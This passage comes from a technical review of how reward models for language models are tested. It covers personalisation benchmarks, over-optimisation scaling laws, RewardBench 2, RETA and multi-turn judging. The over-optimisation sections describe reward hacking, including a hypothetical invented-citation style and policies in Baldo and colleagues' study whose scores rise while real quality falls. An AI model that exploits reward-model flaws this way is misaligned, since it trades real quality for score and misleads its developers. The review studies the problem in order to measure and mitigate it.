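3. Show all four to a language model, which writes a new prompt for each answer that makes it the best choice. One prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents. Another asks how to explain armed robbery to teenagers at a safety workshop.
4. Paraphrase each new prompt twice, which gives twelve prompts for the four answers.

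Pairwise accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the intended answer outscores one of the other three. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it outscores all three. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of all four answers.

In this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time. Each answer is the intended one equally often, so this model would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four, however strongly it favoured long or formal answers. Its consistency would be 100%, so a high consistency score means little unless accuracy is also high.

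| Model | Pairwise | Best-of-four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "YES" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Chance | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

The best models clearly use the prompt, but they still miss the intended answer about half the time. The large Qwen model and Skywork have the two highest scores on best-of-four, and the scores are nearly equal, but rewording the prompt changed the Qwen model's ranking far more often than Skywork's. Explicit reward models also did better than implicit ones. On pairs, the explicit version of Tülu 3 scored 62.7% and the implicit version scored 55.4%.

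It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the reward models. The prompts describe a situation without stating the preferred style, so two of the answers may suit some prompts. Two language models checked the items, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the items, but Zhou and Li don't report how often people chose the intended answer on the same choices. If people did so only 60% of the time, a score of 49% would be quite good.

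The artificial construction could also make the test too easy. The model that wrote each prompt had seen the answer, so the prompt and answer may share details that real users would not mention. DeepSeek-V3.2 helped select the items and was then tested on them. The benchmark is entirely in English. It also covers only style, so a model that does well on it might still fail to follow a request for a religious reply.

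Naming a group in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make reward models match that group. When Elle added a description of the person answering each survey question, the models matched that person's group hardly any better, and often worse. More specific wishes give better results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers in which only one meets a particular user's criteria, and according to Raj the best models reach 75.9% on a benchmark of this kind. But in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, partly because the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

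### Inferring a person's standard from a few choices

People often can't describe what they want but can choose between options. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) include some of a new person's choices in a model's input and have it predict the next one without retraining.

In their setup, a list of numbers (features) describes each answer, and each person has a list of weights θ that says how much each feature matters to them. Let d be the difference between the features of two answers. The person's reward difference is then d · θ. Let z be +1 if the person chooses the first answer and −1 if they choose the second. The model averages z × d over the example choices to get a summary s, and predicts:

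P(first answer preferred) = σ(s · U d_new)

Here d_new is the feature difference for the new pair, and U is a matrix learned from other people's choices. If someone keeps choosing answers with more examples and less jargon, s is positive for examples and negative for jargon.

Predictions can go wrong for people unlike those in training, because choices barely distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones. A person chooses the better answer 98.2% of the time when the reward difference is 4, and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. A fixed U can't correct this flattening for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

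Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. Under this assumption, with t as the response time:

d · θ = ½ × (average z) / (average t)

When the reward difference doubles from 4 to 8, the average z rises only from 0.96 to 0.999, but the average time halves, from 0.12 to 0.06 in the model's units. Dividing the average z by the average time recovers the full difference.

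In simulations with a new type of person, using response times raised accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for the simple model above and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2, a small language model. For familiar types, accuracy fell by 6 points for the simple model and 2 points for GPT-2. The researchers then used 42 people's real choices between foods, holding out some of the people as a new type. Response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

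None of these experiments involved choosing between language model answers. The features in the food study came from each participant's own earlier ratings of the foods, so the model already had a good deal of information about their tastes. Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because long answers take longer to read and users get distracted. The theory also averages times over several people with identical preferences, so a developer would first have to find such people.

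The proof that choices are not enough applies to the simple model, in which U is fixed. But ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from choices alone, given enough varied pairs. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a shared set of features from many people, then fits a new user's weights from a few dozen ranked pairs.

Anyone testing either method on chatbot answers should set aside some of each new person's choices and compare the model's accuracy on them when it is given no examples, examples from that person, and the same number of examples from a stranger. If a stranger's examples help just as much, the person's own examples have taught the model only about the task. The examples should also be recent, since a person may want something different a year later.

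## Whether test accuracy predicts results when the reward model is used

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the answers and checked how the reward model ranked them. In practice, developers use the reward model's scores to select answers, and the highest-scoring answers include both the best ones and the ones the model overrates most. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs, so it can miss an error that becomes common among the high-scoring answers users see.

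### How selection finds a rare error

Suppose a policy writes 1 answer in 100 in a flawed style, such as backing every claim with an invented citation. The reward model ranks all other answers correctly but always gives the flawed style the highest score. Best-of-N then returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N answers has the flaw:

P(flawed answer returned) = 1 − 0.99ᴺ

This gives 15% for best-of-16, 63% for best-of-100 and 99% for best-of-500.

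The problem would barely show up in an accuracy test. About 2% of random answer pairs include a flawed answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. With 1,000 test pairs, a drop that small is within the sampling error.

Training can amplify the flaw even more. The derivation of DPO gives a formula for the best policy. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, all sound answers have the same score, and answers in the flawed style score 0.5 higher, the formula multiplies the odds of the flawed style by e⁵, or about 148. This raises its share of answers from 1% to 60%. If the flawed style scores 1 point higher, its share rises from 1% to more than 99%.

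### The 2022 experiment on over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so a large reward model took their place:

1. Treat the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, and call them the gold reward.
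2. Use the gold reward to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and hold out 10% for testing.
3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels.
4. Optimise a policy against a small model's scores, and record the gold reward along the way.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] over the optimised policy's answers, and it is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

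best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they erode. Both depend on the reward model and the method. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.

For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For best-of-16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so its square root, d, is 1.35. The table continues the calculation with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

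| N | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α / (2β). In this example, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain, and going from 147 to 60,000 answers loses a third of that maximum. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

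Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

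Random error in the scores can't fully explain the fall in gold reward. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, half of every gain in score would be a gain in quality, and the gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens.

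They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to over-optimisation under best-of-1,000 sampling. However, the gold model labelled every pair without noise, and the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. The gold model and the small models also had the same architecture and may have shared some mistakes, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is with human judges.

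### Later tests with other methods and more data

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

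More preference data improves best-of-N results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest models), so the exact formula is uncertain. M and √M fitted much worse.

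Their theory limits the possible gain in real quality to:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so moving the policy further stops helping once K exceeds the data term. With p = 1, the limit set by the data rises by only 38% when the number of comparisons goes from a thousand to a million.

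The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise to new answers. The formula may help explain why returns diminish, but it isn't a sound basis for choosing N.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

A recent experiment shows over-optimisation with current models and reward models trained on human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies to counselling patients and, separately, short stories. They compared training on the reward model alone with a method that adds penalties during training:

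1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores and whether each one beat the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty. The habit has to appear in answers to at least two prompts, and a second check discards duplicates.
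3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current penalties.
4. The training reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The table shows quality on outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories. The reward model's score is an average over late checkpoints.

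| Training | Reward model's score | Best quality | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward score was worse. Without penalties, quality fell after its peak while the score kept rising. Penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it.

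Many of the habits were harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". This kind of repetition would be hard to detect with a test that scores one answer at a time.

Baldo and colleagues then tried longer exchanges, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model received the earlier conversation along with each reply it scored, so it could in principle have given repeated openings lower scores. The policy still exploited it, using some of the same patterns, and quality again rose and then fell. Penalties kept quality high. The training reward averaged the scores for single replies and did not assess the conversation as a whole.

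They also tried to repair the reward model by building about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the bad habits, adding them to the original 30,000 or so, and retraining. Test accuracy was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after. A new policy still exploited the retrained model, mostly through different habits. Test accuracy did not reveal that either reward model could be exploited.

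The main weakness is that language models also judged quality. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the main counselling results, so the penalties may have favoured the kind of response it scores highly. But when another model, Kimi K3, was the judge, final scores were still higher with penalties (4.06) than without (3.54).

### Why a low average error is no guarantee

Under the bound from Tang and colleagues, introduced at the start, a reward model's average error on a policy's answers is at most C × ε. The flawed style shows that the error can reach this limit. Suppose flawed answers deserve a reward of 0 but get 1, and all other scores are correct. If 1 answer in 100 is flawed, the root-mean-square error ε is √0.01, or 0.1. For a policy that writes only flawed answers, C is 10, so the limit is 1, which equals the reward model's actual average error on that policy's answers.

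If the flaw were a hundred times rarer, affecting 1 answer in 10,000, ε would fall to 0.01. But C would rise to 100 for a policy that had fully adopted the flawed style, so its average error would still be 1. No ε above zero is therefore low enough to guarantee a good policy under unlimited optimisation. A lower ε does help when optimisation is limited, since best-of-100 would return an answer with the rarer flaw only 1% of the time.

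The bound has other demanding assumptions besides a true reward that never changes. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, every answer the policy might write must have some chance of appearing in the source data, and C must be finite. Calculating the bound also requires the error relative to the true reward, which preference labels don't measure directly, so a developer can't get a guarantee by putting a test accuracy of 80% into the formula.

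Tang and colleagues add two more terms to bound the gap between a policy's measured and true performance. One comes from evaluating the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers, and the other from capping extreme values in the KL penalty. Using more evaluation prompts shrinks the first term but doesn't change the reward model's error, so a very precise estimate of the average reward score can still be a poor measure of quality.

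Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the plain fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The pessimistic version lowers the scores of answers that the data gives little information about. The proof requires the data to cover good answers well enough.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

If ordinary accuracy can miss these failures, a benchmark needs evidence that its scores predict results when the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for best-of-N and for training.

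The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Overlap matters because a benchmark that borrows prompts from a maths test may predict results on that test just because the questions are the same. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so picking at random would be right 25% of the time on those items.

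In a best-of-N test, one policy wrote 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, and 113 reward models each chose one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

That is a strong correlation, but it covers a wide range of reward models, while a developer usually chooses among the best few. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, and the top candidates' scores have a third of the full spread, the correlation among them would be only about 0.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models between scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training.

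Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. A low score on RewardBench 2 was a rough sign of a weak reward model. But among reward models that suited the training setup, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar results, close to those of DPO.

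Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, but also when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a top reward model's training recipe on one's own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They tested only one starting policy, so the effect may be larger or smaller with others.

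Malik and colleagues also cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary among a policy's answers. A reward model that ranks ten answers perfectly but scores them all between 2.00 and 2.01 gives the policy very little signal about which answers are better.

### Picking the pairs on which two models disagree

Two good reward models agree on most pairs, so labelling random pairs is an inefficient way to compare them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the strongest disagreements instead:

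1. Collect 1,000 prompts and five answers to each, written by varied language models.
2. Score every answer with every reward model. Rescale each model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
3. For two reward models A and B, compute the discrepancy D for each pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt.
4. Keep the ten pairs with the largest D, and ask a judge which answer is better.
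5. Repeat for every two reward models, and turn the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model.

With s for the rescaled scores, the discrepancy is:

D = |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

Ten reward models form 45 combinations of two, so the competition needs 450 judgments. Judging every pair in the pool would take 10,000. The table compares some of the results with RewardBench 2 scores from Malik and colleagues.

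| Reward model | Rank in competition | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

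The model in last place has the highest RewardBench 2 score in the table and did very well on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in seventh place, was among the best models on RMGAP, which tests whether scores follow the user's wishes. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust such models are, though the competition itself could also be misleading.

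The last model's overall accuracy could be much higher than its 24.9% agreement rate, which seems to come almost entirely from pairs where the two reward models chose opposite answers. The ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%, as they would in that case. If models A and B disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, B is right on 250 of those, and both are right on 8,500 of the others, then B is right on only 25% of the disagreements. Its overall accuracy is still 87.5%, 5 points below A's 92.5%.

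The choice of judge seems to be a smaller problem. The main results rely on one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. On 200 of the selected pairs, it agreed with the majority vote of three language-technology researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other AI judges agreed almost as often. But the researchers may not share the tastes of ordinary users.

The rescaling is more worrying, because one extreme score can change which pairs the competition selects. Suppose A's scores run from −10 to 10, and B's do too, except for one garbled answer that B scores at −190. After rescaling, a gap of 4 points becomes 0.2 for A but 0.02 for B. The pairs with the largest discrepancies will mostly be those where A's gap is large, whatever B's gap is. If A is usually right when its gap is large, it will win most of the disagreements, even if B is just as accurate overall.

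Besides extreme scores, large offsets between prompts could also be the cause. The rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores in the whole pool, so large offsets widen a reward model's range, and rescaling then shrinks the gaps between its scores within each prompt.

Luo and colleagues repeated the competition five times with different prompts and answers, and the ranking hardly changed. A single outlying score is unlikely to explain the ranking, but a reward model that regularly produces extreme scores or large offsets would be at a disadvantage in every repeat. A simple check would be to divide each model's score gaps between answers to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those gaps, select the pairs again and see whether the ranking changes.

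The low ranks may also reflect a real fault. In several of Luo and colleagues' examples, a reward model chose a short answer where the judge preferred a fuller one. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise long answers too much, and a search for extreme disagreements would be good at exposing this. The competition is therefore useful for finding faults, but its ranking is weak evidence about which model is best overall.

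### Testing the answers a model ranks highest

A more direct approach is to measure the quality of the answers that the reward model would select. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure called RETA, short for "reliable at η". For each prompt, it takes the share η of answers with the highest scores and computes:

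RETA(η) = average quality of the selected answers / average quality of all answers

It then averages the result over prompts. Random selection gives 1, and a value of 1.06 means the selected answers score 6% above average on the judge's scale.

The researchers had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 256 answers to each of 100 prompts from Anthropic Helpful, and had GPT-4 rate every answer. These ratings can be reused to test other reward models. The table shows five of the reward models the researchers tested.

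| Reward model | Accuracy on published test pairs | Accuracy on Llama's answers | RETA(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 1.063 |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 1.061 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.039 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 1.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 1.032 |
| Perfect selection | 100% | 100% | 1.184 |

RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy on the published pairs but was worse than chance on Llama's answers to prompts from the same test set. Chen and colleagues suspect that test pairs leaked into its training data. The judge also changed from people to GPT-4, but most of the other reward models did at least as well under GPT-4. RAFT-3B achieved 20% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring, compared with 34% for Starling-7B.

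Even accuracy on the policy's own answers isn't enough to predict results when the reward model is used. Ziya-7B ranked 72% of pairs of those answers correctly, but the quarter it scored highest was only slightly better than the quarter RAFT-3B scored highest. Pairwise accuracy counts mistakes among mediocre answers as much as mistakes among the best ones.

However, the top quarter is too broad to test best-of-100. If the policy writes 1% of its answers in the flawed style and they all get the highest scores, they make up only 4% of the top quarter but 64% of the top 1/64. Chen and colleagues also plot RETA for smaller shares. For DeBERTa-0.3B and Ziya-7B, the quality of the selected answers begins to fall when the share becomes very small.

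Small shares give noisier results. The top 1/64 of 256 answers is four per prompt, or 400 over the benchmark, compared with 6,400 for the top quarter. Chen and colleagues leave open whether RETA predicts the results of training. GPT-4 supplied the quality ratings and also judged the comparisons offered in support of the measure, so its biases could affect both.

### Matching the test to the use

| Use | Suitable test | Main limitation |
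|---|---|---|
| Making a shortlist of public reward models | RewardBench 2, especially the parts closest to the task | Small differences near the top mean little |
| Best-of-N | Quality of the selected answers, with the planned policy and the planned N | A new policy needs new judgments |
| Keeping the top 30% of answers to each prompt | RETA(0.3) on similar answers | Says nothing about comparing scores across prompts |
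| Finding weaknesses in two close candidates | Pairs with the largest disagreement, judged by people | Doesn't show how common the weaknesses are |
| Choosing between two close candidates | A random sample of all pairs on which they choose differently | Doesn't measure behaviour under optimisation |
| Training a policy | A trial run with outside checks of quality | Expensive, and the result may not hold for longer runs |

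For a trial run, the developer should save the policy at regular intervals and have people compare answers from successive versions on new prompts. With 400 independent comparisons, the 95% interval around an even split is about 45% to 55%. If the later version wins only 43% of the time while its reward score is still rising, training has gone too far, and the developer should return to the earlier version. The judges should also read a batch of answers from each version side by side, because they can't tell from a single story about a galactic empire that the policy keeps writing the same one.

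## From judging single replies to judging whole conversations

Most preference pairs contain two replies to the same conversation history. This limits the work of labelling, because the annotator has only two new messages to compare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that even when common preference datasets include longer conversations, the two in a pair usually differ only in their last reply.

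Suppose a user asks for a week of dinner recipes. One assistant first asks about allergies, and another writes the full plan at once. An annotator who sees only these replies may well choose the plan, because the user hasn't yet mentioned a nut allergy. When the second assistant later has to replace three of the dishes, annotators can compare two versions of the correction. But both versions follow the same mistake, so comparing them can't show whether making and fixing it was worse than asking first. Annotators can use such pairs to spot a reply that contradicts an earlier message, but not to judge which of two assistants was more consistent over the whole conversation.

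### Why comparing replies does not rank conversations

Take two conversations, A and B, that open with the same request. A reward model gives their replies these scores:

| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A, after adding 3 to every reply at its second turn | 2 | 4 | 6 |

When two conversations start from the same history, annotators can compare their first replies directly. The second replies follow different first replies and different user responses, so annotators compare each one only with other possible replies at the same point in its own conversation.

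Adding 3 to the score of every possible reply at that point leaves the differences between those replies the same, so no single-reply comparison changes and the reward model fits its training data exactly as well as before. But A's total rises from 3 to 6, and A now beats B. Comparing only the last scores doesn't avoid the problem, because A's last score rises from 1 to 4 while B's stays at 3. The added 3 is another prompt offset, with the conversation history as the prompt.

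The offset matters when a policy learns to maximise its total score over a conversation. The policy could raise the total by steering users towards histories with high offsets, even if its replies there are no better.

Comparisons of whole conversations remove the ambiguity. Suppose annotators choose B over A 73% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the totals. Then B's total must be 1 point higher, as in the original scores. If A had the extra 3 points, the model would predict that annotators choose B only 12% of the time. One comparison determines the offset between two histories, so a dataset needs enough comparisons to link many histories. Ratings of whole conversations on a common scale would also work.

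A developer could instead assume that annotators already judge each reply by the best conversation it could lead to. If users also respond predictably, the loss over a conversation is the sum of how far each reply fell short of the best one available. Suppose B's first reply fell short by 1, A's second fell short by 2, and the other two replies were the best available. B then lost less than A, and offsets can't change this because each shortfall compares replies to the same history. But this assumption is demanding, since the annotators would have had to foresee the nut allergy.

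### Training on pairs that differ over several turns

In an early test, Bai and colleagues (2022) measured how reward model accuracy changed with the number of exchanges in a conversation. They had collected the Anthropic Helpful data for the same paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Accuracy was highest on the first exchange and roughly constant after that. The replies in each pair shared a history, so the test covered late replies but not the ranking of whole conversations.

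Li and colleagues created pairs that differ over several turns:

1. Take a conversation from the Skywork preference dataset and cut it off after a randomly chosen turn.
2. Have Gemini 1.5 Pro play both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. Label this conversation as preferred.
3. Continue the same opening a second time. At each turn, have the assistant invent a slightly different request and answer that one instead.
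4. Leave the invented requests out of the transcript, so that the assistant seems to keep missing the point. Label this conversation as rejected.

The comparison used two reward models, one trained on about 73,000 original pairs and the other on those plus about 31,000 new ones. Each was tested with best-of-N sampling over three turns. At each turn, a smaller model wrote N candidate replies (up to 8), the reward model picked one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered as the user. Gemini then judged the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the model with the extra data, by a margin that generally grew with N. On RewardBench, which consists mainly of single replies, the extra data raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%, with most of the gain in reasoning.

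Gemini generated the added data, played the user and judged the result, so the reward model may have learned to match Gemini's judgments rather than people's. Three turns is also short, and the reward models could process only 2,048 tokens.

The test also never required the reward model to compare two different conversations, because the candidates at each turn shared a history. The model could therefore have won by judging single replies better, as its RewardBench gain suggests. Adding 31,000 single-turn pairs made in the same way to the baseline's data would show whether the contrast over several turns matters. Both reward models trained for the same number of steps, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the other model went through its data about 1.5 times. Some of the difference could come from the baseline overfitting.

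*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. Human annotators scored and compared individual turns, then whole conversations. The researchers trained some judge models on pairs of replies with a shared history and others on pairs of whole conversations that began with the same question.

Single-turn preferences were easier to learn than preferences about whole conversations. Training on either kind of judgment helped to predict the other, but training on whole conversations to predict single-turn judgments worked better than the reverse. Training on more turns improved predictions for later turns, but the benefit shrank as the conversations went on.

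Transfer between judging single replies and judging whole conversations may be weaker than it looks, because annotators judged the conversations with their turn scores already in mind, which would make the two sets of labels more alike. General-purpose models did poorly on both kinds of judgment, with five models from 2024 and 2025 averaging between 50% and 55% accuracy. Low accuracy on conversations is therefore not just a result of their length.

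### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Another approach is to estimate how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a language model with a hidden goal plays the user and continues the conversation several times after each candidate reply. The reply's value is:

value(reply) = average of R(history + reply + continuation)

R scores the whole conversation up to the end of the continuation:

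R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success measures, for example, how closely the finished document matches a reference. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The third term is a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement.

In the dinner example, suppose three continuations after the immediate plan score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while three after the question about allergies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The question has the higher average, 0.7 compared with 0.5, even though it contains no recipes. R scores every conversation on the same scale, so there is no arbitrary constant added to the scores for each history.

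Wu and colleagues used these values to train Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and a version trained with DPO on fresh conversations.

| Policy | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths correct | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
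| Trained on estimated values | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The gains in task success are modest. The maths test has 200 problems, so the 4-point gain over the instructed model amounts to eight problems, with an unpaired 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 points. The gain in interactivity is large, but a language model rated interactivity, and the training reward also included such ratings.

There is better evidence that looking ahead helps. On the document task, Wu and colleagues got better results from rewards that looked one to three turns ahead than from a reward that applied the same measures to the immediate reply only. They also asked 201 people to write documents with different assistants, and the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

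The estimates are accurate only if the simulated user behaves like real users. If it always answers clarifying questions patiently and real users don't, the policy will learn to ask too many. Looking a few turns ahead also misses effects that appear over weeks.

### Reading long inputs

A model that judges whole conversations has to find what matters in a long text. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LongRM*, mainly on generative reward models and general language models. Each model read a question and a long context, then chose the better of two answers. Automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference, determined which answer counted as better. The table shows accuracy in percent by context length in tokens, with accuracy on RewardBench's short pairs for comparison.

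| Model | 4k | 16k | 32k | 128k | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 42.6 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60.3 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 87.0 | 78.1 |

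A good RewardBench score did not guarantee accuracy on long inputs. Many outputs failed to follow the required format, so scores far below 50% don't mean that a model preferred the worse answers. Explicit reward models can't fail this way because they only output a number. The two in the study were already fairly accurate, and long-context training improved them by only about 2 points.

Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B did much better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. Extra text is unlikely to make judging easier, so the longest pairs were probably easier for some other reason. The columns therefore mix the effect of length with differences in difficulty.

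To make the training data for the last row, Tang and colleagues picked out the passages needed to judge the answers, had a strong model judge from those alone, and then put the remaining text back. Each long example therefore has a label based on its short version. The same method could be used to build a test in which only the length changes.

Newer models still have trouble with long contexts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only output a decision, alongside DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three lost accuracy as contexts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of evidence near the middle. The questions had known answers, so a preference test might give different results. *ATLAS* (2026) recommends testing at a series of fixed lengths to measure any decline, and notes that the position of the evidence also affects success.

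Assistants often keep notes on a long conversation instead of rereading it, and a reward model may have to judge those notes. In *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models compared pairs of such notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.8% overall and 68.3% on dialogue. In some dialogue pairs, both sets of notes led to equally correct answers, but one set had skipped several turns. Claude judged these pairs correctly 84% of the time with one note-taking system and 46% with another, so how well it spotted the gaps depended heavily on how the notes were written.

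### Judging the records of AI agents

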